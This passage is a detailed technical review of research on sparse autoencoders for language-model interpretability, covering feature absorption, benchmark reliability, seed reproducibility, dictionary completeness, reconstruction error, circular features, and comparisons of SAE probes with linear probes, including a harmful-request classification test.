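Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested method for reducing absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes nested dictionaries that are trained together. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 features and the next the first 4,000, and each must reconstruct the activations using only its own features. The smallest dictionary has no room for a feature as narrow as "short", so its "starts with S" feature is more likely to fire on that word too.

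Karvonen and colleagues compared this design with six others, training more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. SAEBench scores each SAE on eight measures. Besides loss recovered, absorption and automated interpretability scores, they include:

- sparse probing, in which a classifier detects a known concept from a few features;
- RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still says that people there speak French;
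- unlearning, which tests whether suppressing certain features removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact;
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), in which removing features should stop a biased classifier from relying on, say, gender to guess a profession;
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), in which removing the features for one class should damage the classifier for that class and no other.

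The rankings often differed from the ranking by reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features instead of the number at each token, recovered the most loss, and Matryoshka SAEs were among the weaker designs. But Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. The original ReLU SAE recovered the least loss, but it was the best at detecting concepts from a single feature at an L0 above 200.

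Larger dictionaries recovered more loss and had features that were easier to explain, but in most designs they were worse at isolating concepts and had more absorption. Only Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR as they grew, and their absorption scores worsened only slightly. These results qualify the encouraging trend that Gao and colleagues had seen, since their measures did not include absorption.

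*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) weakens part of this evidence. Chanin scored copies of SAEs saved throughout training. With 500 features removed, the SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, so less-trained SAEs scored better than more-trained ones. With fewer features removed, the scores were noisy. One dictionary's TPP score with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, but two single measurements would have to differ by 0.083 to show a reliable difference. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

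He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, the best SAE was different for each seed. The benchmark did better with SAEs of very different designs, where the rankings from different measures correlated moderately, at 0.44 on average, compared with 0.08 for the similar SAEs.

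SCR and TPP are therefore weaker evidence for Matryoshka SAEs than they were in 2025. The absorption results, which Chanin did not audit, still support these SAEs, and so do the RAVEL results, since RAVEL's overall score held up fairly well. The benchmark is unreliable for judging the small changes that most papers on SAE design propose.

### Retraining with another seed

Conjecture's researchers suggested in 2022 that two dictionaries should closely match if both contain a model's true directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M. Both trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

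An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. The team called a feature shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

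Features found in only one dictionary were harder to explain on average, but some were still meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed unrelated to law. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have learned that the model's activations distinguish these citations.

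How much dictionaries agree depends partly on their design. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries agreed less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations but not a complete or unique list of the model's features. This problem does not arise with neurons, because a trained model has only one set of them.

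Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature in many SAEs was to have a similar counterpart after retraining. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones each contributed little and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Counting every feature equally, as Paulo and Belrose did, therefore makes dictionaries look less reproducible than they are in practice.

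Even the unstable features were not random. Suppose a model represents a concept as a point in a plane rather than as a strength along one line. One SAE might cover the plane with a north–south feature and an east–west feature, while another might use two diagonal ones. Both SAEs would have found the same plane, but none of their features would closely match. Gerasimov and colleagues showed on synthetic data that SAEs can reliably recover such a space while dividing it differently each time. Neither a neuron nor a single dictionary feature is the right unit for studying these concepts.

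Better training may also reduce the differences. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes an extra constraint on the SAE's weights and uses the same cosine threshold of 0.7 to test whether features recur. It excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions are barely aligned, so its percentages would not be directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose.

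### Random transformers

A feature could recur in every dictionary and still reflect the text more than anything the model had learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much the usual scores depend on learning by training SAEs on models that had learned little or nothing. They first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

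The experiment used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared each trained model with its state before training and with two versions whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A control gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removed even the token's identity.

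A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens were ones on which the feature fired. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also generally closer to those of the trained versions than to the control's. Loss recovered was uninformative for the random versions, because a random model predicts text very badly whether it runs on real or rebuilt activations.

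Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature's activation was concentrated on one token or spread over many. In trained models, features in later layers covered a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represented something about meaning, whereas features at every depth of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. For example, a feature from layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on phrases about economic development, while one from layer 20 of a random version fired on "Stark" in text about both Starkville and Tony Stark.

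This suggests that the scores are high because words are already sparse and random layers can preserve or even increase that sparsity. An SAE can then find a direction for "Stark", and a judge can easily predict when it fires. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. Their result undermines the use of average scores, including those that favoured dictionary features over neurons in 2023, as proof that features reflect learned computation. It does not affect evidence from interventions, such as the ablation of the "short" feature.

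### Tests with known answers

Researchers do not know the true features of a language model, so they have gone back to testing dictionaries on artificial data, now on a larger scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, combined 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions are active only when another is, some tend to be active together, and a few are active far more often than the rest. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries presumably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

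Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. An SAE based on matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the vector, subtracts it, and repeats this with what remains, which is closer to the search that theory recommends. It reconstructed the vectors more accurately, but it did so by using accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the directions themselves. No design recovered everything, even though the data met the assumptions behind SAEs exactly.

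*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, using the correct number of features and L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test.

Crowding may account for much of the disagreement between these tests. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If all active concepts have strength 1, the combined interference on any one of them is roughly this overlap times the square root of the number of other active concepts.

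| Test | Directions and dimensions | Active at once | Rough interference | What SAEs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 in 256 | 5 | 0.13 | Nearly everything |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 | 34 | 0.21 | A part, depending on the design |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 0.44 | Almost nothing, except TopK in one version |

Nobody knows where a real language model would fall in this table. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their test is about as crowded as a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would be with a billion concepts. If that is roughly right, the harshest test may be too pessimistic. Even so, both 2026 tests show that an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features. David Chanin contributed to most of the work on absorption and benchmarks, so independent checks are especially valuable.

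### Polysemanticity inside the dictionary

SAEs removed some polysemanticity and moved some of it into the features' directions, which the usual ratings don't measure. For example, the direction of the "short" feature carries at least two concepts, the word and its first letter, and the model uses both. But the feature fires on only one word, so a rater who sees only the text that activates it would call it perfectly monosemantic. Other researchers have split such directions further by training a second SAE on the decoder of the first. Chanin and colleagues cite a feature for "Einstein" that split into components including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

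The features are also still partly polysemantic. Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of their features' randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. They hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would fix this. But larger dictionaries have since turned out to increase absorption in most designs, so size alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

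Dictionaries also spread single concepts over several features, through both splitting and absorption. This makes it harder to remove a concept from a model or confirm that it is absent, because researchers have to find every feature that carries part of it. It is a much smaller problem when explaining why a particular feature fired, and for that purpose most dictionary features are probably still easier to work with than most neurons.

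## Estimating what a dictionary leaves out

One advantage of neurons over any dictionary is that they can be listed completely. The contributions of all of a model's MLP neurons add up to exactly what its MLP layers write to the residual stream, so nothing is missing from the list, even though a researcher may not understand it. A dictionary is easier to read, but the researcher chooses its size, and no size is obviously large enough. Anyone who replaces neurons with dictionary features therefore has to ask how much of the model the dictionary leaves out, as well as how good its features are.

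Feature completeness is the share of what the model represents that the dictionary contains. Nobody can calculate it directly for a language model, because the total is unknown.

A dictionary may have no feature for a concept, or its features may not add up to the activation vector, which leaves an error term. The model may also compute with something other than a sparse set of directions, such as a position on a circle. Adding features should help with missing concepts, but it may remove only part of the error and may not help with circular representations at all.

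A concept missing from the dictionary usually adds to the reconstruction error, but the tests on artificial data had already shown that a dictionary can be incomplete even when the error is small. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained another 200 SAEs on such data, and none recovered all the known features despite almost perfect reconstruction.

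### The London boroughs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance and averaged fewer than 300 active features per token.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a dictionary covered a concept by giving the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each of the five features that were most active on the last token, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass.

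Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

That figure could be too low for the boroughs themselves, since a suitable feature might have ranked sixth or had a poor explanation. It is more likely to be too high as a guide to everything Sonnet represents, because most boroughs appear in text far more often than the streets in them. The team did not report a figure for streets.

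A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. The dictionary may represent the boroughs without features the same way, but someone searching it for one of those boroughs would not find a matching feature.

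Coverage also depends on what counts as a match. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a fixed list of 159 classes to test SAEs trained on vectors from AlphaEarth, a model of the Earth's surface. A class counted as covered if at least one unit distinguished it with an AUROC of at least 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The SAEs covered 111 to 146 classes, compared with 151 for the original coordinates and 153 for PCA. Because the threshold is low, a coordinate weakly related to many classes can cover all of them without distinguishing any of them well. Language models might give different results, but any comparison of coverage between neurons and dictionary features would have the same problem.

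### How fast the dictionary has to grow

Templeton and colleagues also tested what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They chose 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

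The cut-off was similar in all four categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature if its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, so the cut-off fell more slowly as dictionaries grew than their nominal sizes suggest.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
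|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | About 1 token in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About 1 token in 3 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | About 1 token in 12 million |

The same relation gives a rough size for a dictionary that covers rarer concepts. If a local politician's name appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including one for that politician. That is more than 80 times as many live features as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of features were dead again, the full dictionary would need nearly 3 billion.

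The compute needed for training would grow even faster. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, learning 80 times as many features would take about 80 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so it would be roughly 7,000 times as high.

This is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries. It is also unclear why rare concepts lack features. Sonnet and the SAEs were trained on very similar data, so a concept that is rare for one is probably rare for the other. The SAEs may have been trained on too few examples of it, or Sonnet itself may represent it less clearly. More SAE training would fix only the first problem.

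Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in this one layer. They expected that finding all the features in every layer by the same method would take much more computation than Anthropic had used to train Sonnet.

### Whether any size is the right one

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary represent new concepts, and others are finer versions of old ones. In Sonnet's dictionaries, one feature for San Francisco became two and then eleven as the dictionaries grew. The two larger dictionaries also had features for earthquakes, but the smallest had no similar features nearby.

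Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units don't divide into smaller ones). Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

The method, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers replace the old features with the new one that duplicates them. There were too many combinations to test every one, so they classified features by their cosine similarity with the closest feature in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they treated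 a feature as new if that similarity was below 0.7.

In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one were new by this standard. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. New features kept appearing as dictionary size increased to 12,288.

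However, the features in larger dictionaries are less atomic. To show this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of another GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It split the direction for the Android operating system into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the explanations of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

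The components closely resembled the features of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A large dictionary therefore consists partly of combinations of features that a smaller one lists separately. Leask and colleagues explain this with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The nine are sparser, so training favours them, but they contain no new information.

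They conclude that no single size is likely to give a complete list of atomic features. The study gives strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete but weaker evidence about very large ones, since it covered only GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and included no dictionary near the size of Sonnet's largest. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remaining variance might be specific to each concept, in which case those features would not be just combinations.

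Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a single underlying list of features. They prove that if a model builds its vectors sparsely from a fixed list, SAEs of increasing size should recover more and more of it, starting with the most common features. The proof assumes that the features occur in varied enough combinations and that the SAE has a suitable level of sparsity.

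For example, someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a pavement could describe the view more quickly with a single word for the pair. But to describe a tree alone, they would have to add a second word that means "without the pavement". When both kinds of scene are common, separate words for the tree and the pavement are more efficient.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in 4,000-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. The two largest sizes were best at recovering both general and specific concepts in hierarchies such as geography and species. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. SAEBench found that absorption usually gets worse as dictionaries grow. The two results conflict unless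 differences in the models, the sparsity or the tests explain them.

The 70% figure shows that many common features aren't artefacts of one dictionary size, but it doesn't measure how many features the largest dictionary is missing. Peng and colleagues describe the true number as unknown and probably very large.

### What is in the error

According to the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's dictionaries, some reconstruction error would remain however large the dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what this error consists of. It uses "dark matter" to mean all the unexplained variance, though other researchers have also used the term for very rare features that no SAE has found.

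For each of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map that predicted the error vector from the original activation vector. On tokens not used for fitting, the maps explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance.

Suppose an activation vector is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where the two directions are at right angles, and the SAE has a feature only for d₁. The error is then 2d₂, the part of the vector along d₂. A linear map can compute this part exactly from the activation, whatever the strengths of the two concepts. Missing concepts should therefore produce error that is largely a linear function of the activation, though overlap between directions makes this less exact in real cases.

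The remaining, nonlinear error may have a different source. In one middle layer of each Gemma model, with L0 fixed, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. If this continues, larger dictionaries will never remove it. But in the four other layers that Engels and colleagues examined in this way, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size. They had few SAEs to compare in those layers, so a permanent minimum is plausible but has not been established.

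They ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that the SAE had the right features but its encoder selected poorly among them. Replacing the encoder with a slower search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The second was that the linear map only corrected the SAE's tendency to underestimate activations. If so, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the original vector, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

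Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error, which were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the nonlinear error may still include some missing concepts.

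When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. An explanation based only on the dictionary features would therefore leave out something that affects the output. Larger and smaller SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens, so a bigger dictionary may not help much with a passage that a small one reconstructs poorly.

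### Circles and other shapes

A list of directions, however long, may not capture everything a model represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months, for example to work out which day is two days after Saturday.

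Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday on the positive horizontal axis. A dictionary feature for that half of the axis would fire at 1 on Monday, at 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and not at all on the other days. Together with features for the other three half-axes, it would reconstruct every day exactly. But none of the four features would correspond to a single day, and none would show that moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees. A dictionary with one feature per day would be easier to read, but it wouldn't show this rule either.

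If the positions between the days also mean something, an SAE could keep adding features for narrower and narrower arcs without covering any new concept.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how this might affect large dictionaries. Their model treats training as a choice of how many features, nᵢ, to give each concept i. The SAE has N features in total and minimises

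Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often the concept occurs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that concept when it has nᵢ features. For an ordinary concept, a second feature doesn't reduce the loss, so the SAE covers the N most common concepts. This fits the pattern in Sonnet's dictionaries.

For a curved concept, every extra feature may reduce the loss a little more. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls as n^(−β), and that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to N. If α is larger, rare concepts are worth so little that the SAE does better by adding features to common curved ones. The number covered then grows only as

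N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger covers only five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts when β was well below α, because nearly all its features went to the curved one.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this. When the team trained SAEs on artificial points spread over spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. A speculative estimate of α, based on how language models improve with size, is between 0.07 and 0.34, which would be large enough to cause the problem.

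However, those points were all the same distance from the centre, whereas a real concept can be present more or less strongly. When the distance varied, adding features stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that curved concepts will not take up most of a large dictionary. If many features were crowded onto one curve, each should also point in almost the same direction as its neighbours, and they found few such features in Gemma Scope SAEs.

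Circles may therefore take up fewer features than in the worst case, but someone still has to recognise that the features belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, a dictionary captures such a shape about as accurately as it reconstructs the points on it. Even an accurate reconstruction, however, can come from features that mean little individually.

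The weekday circle is now in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines activations that seem to fall between two days, using 49,678 passages that end in the name of a day. To test whether these activations reflect movement around the circle or a shift caused by the preceding text, it puts all seven days after the same words. If a model uses only the seven points, seven features could adequately list its weekdays, though they still wouldn't explain how it adds them.

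### Finding a concept and ruling one out

Leask and colleagues accept that an incomplete dictionary can still be useful, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Whether a gap matters depends largely on whether the researcher wants to find a concept or show that it is absent.

Templeton and colleagues see two advantages in using a dictionary to find concepts. The SAE only has to be trained once, after which one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find relevant features. A dictionary can also reveal something nobody thought to look for, such as the feature for internal conflict that became active in one of their experiments on deception. Neither advantage requires the dictionary to be complete. If a feature fires on the right text and changing it has the expected effect, the millions of concepts missing from the dictionary don't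 undermine that result.

Ruling a concept out is much harder. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept and that, if it does, the dictionary has a 60% chance of containing a recognisable feature for it. Finding no such feature lowers the probability that the model represents the concept from 50% to 29%. If the concept is so rare that the dictionary would have only a 10% chance of containing a feature for it, the probability falls only to 47%. A researcher who relied on the search would have been wrong about 40% of the London boroughs.

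Anthropic's team wanted to investigate whether suppressing certain features could give high assurance that Claude would not help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Finding some of the relevant features would not be enough, because the model might represent part of the same knowledge through features that nobody had connected with weapons, or in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

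A dictionary may help to detect a concept even if it has no feature for it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a small example from image data. Its SAE was trained without images of tench, a kind of fish, yet combinations of features learned from other classes could detect a substantial share of the tench images. Even when most of the images a combination picked out were tench, it could still miss other tench images.

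A researcher who has labelled examples of the concept can instead train a probe on the whole activation vector, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A negative result is then stronger evidence that the concept is absent, although it might still be present in a form the probe cannot detect. Having the complete list of neurons doesn't solve the problem by itself, as the failed search for an Arabic-script neuron showed.

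## Practical tasks: dictionary features against simpler methods

Early in 2025, three teams tested SAEs on tasks that have a right answer and matter outside interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. SAEBench included a few such tasks, mainly to rank dictionaries against each other. The new tests compared dictionary features with the simpler methods that practitioners would otherwise use.

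Nearly all of these tests involve a linear probe or steering. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, usually by adding a multiple of one direction, to make the output express a concept more strongly.

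### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets for answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the residual stream at the last token, about halfway through the model. To build an SAE probe, they passed this vector through a Gemma Scope SAE, picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the whole vector and with four other standard classifiers.

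An SAE can't add information, because it computes its features from the same vector. The hope was that it would make the right information easier to find. With a dozen labelled examples and thousands of coordinates, a great many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and most of them will fail on new text. If one feature already represents the concept, there is much less room to go wrong. The team therefore expected SAEs to help most when the data was poor, and tried four ways of making it worse:

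- using as few as two training examples;
- making one class as rare as 5% of the examples;
- flipping up to half of the training labels at random;
- testing on a different kind of text, for example after translation into French.

On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in all four conditions, and also with plenty of clean data. The team also tested whether adding SAE probes to the other available methods helped. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on a validation set and then measured its performance on separate test examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference.

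In one dataset, the task is to identify sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A feature with the automatic explanation "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance) on the English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the team tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded less than it did in English, and not at all in French. The feature was therefore narrower than its explanation.

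Some of the earlier evidence for SAE probes depended on weak baselines. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni's team tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Then they gave the ordinary probe a better way to use all the tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

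The SAEs did have one success, a single feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had labelled as grammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their votes contradicted 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the SAE had learned it without seeing the wrong labels.

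Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. They concede that probing is an imperfect test, since even a list of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the supervised methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection test included near misses, such as a related word used in a different sense.

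In the steering test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while one of the methods pushed it towards a concept. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero because it doesn't follow the instruction.

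| Method | Detection (AUC, up to 1) | Steering (up to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
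| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The features were poor detectors of the concepts in their own descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples instead of the descriptions to choose features, detection improved to about the level of counting words. So the dictionaries often contained a fairly good detector, but choosing by description selected a different feature. Wu and colleagues accept that the descriptions partly caused the poor results, because they tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

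Using labels to choose SAE features did not improve steering. Linear probe directions were among the best for detection but steered worse than SAE features.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test on a task closer to AI safety. A classifier had to recognise harmful requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. The test set included jailbreaks absent from the training data, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

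An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new prompts. The team had expected a probe that relied on a few dictionary features to handle new jailbreaks best, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. But probes based on a single feature were much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

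A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The part of the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore contained information useful for recognising harmful requests.

The features revealed flaws in the data, as they had with the grammar dataset. Harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the main comparison. They note that this may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

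The DeepMind team decided to give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs but to keep using them as a tool. The probing results alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. The team also cited negative results from Kantamneni's and Wu's teams, a failed attempt to remove knowledge from a model with SAEs, and known problems such as absorption. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but said they might return to them if someone made progress on the main flaws. The DeepMind post and the study of 113 datasets are not fully independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both.

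### What losing to a probe means

These results do not show that neurons are better units than SAE features. The probe that beat the SAEs could combine every number in the activation vector, and it was trained on labelled examples of the concept it had to detect. A researcher limited to a few neurons would also be at a disadvantage. The tests also used the residual stream, which has no neurons, so comparing neurons with SAE features requires running similar tasks on an MLP layer.

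The results show that a unit can look interpretable and still be the wrong one for a task. This weakens one reason for switching to dictionary features. After the 2023 ratings, it was natural to expect that units that are easier to explain would also be more useful. The "living room" feature had a clear and mostly accurate explanation, yet it failed on a small change that someone relying on the explanation would not have anticipated.

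Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that such tests provide little evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he wrote, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He preferred tests in which a person reads the explanations and decides which features a classifier may use. In one such experiment, on a gender-biased classifier like the one in SAEBench, researchers removed the bias without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well there, though he thought selecting features this way could still matter for harder cases.

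Nanda replied that he would have been content if the SAEs had come close. He thought the large gap suggested either that "harmful intent" is not a single concept in the model or that the SAEs had failed to find it. In the first case, the SAEs may have been working correctly, but they still lacked a feature for something people want to monitor.

### Better features for steering

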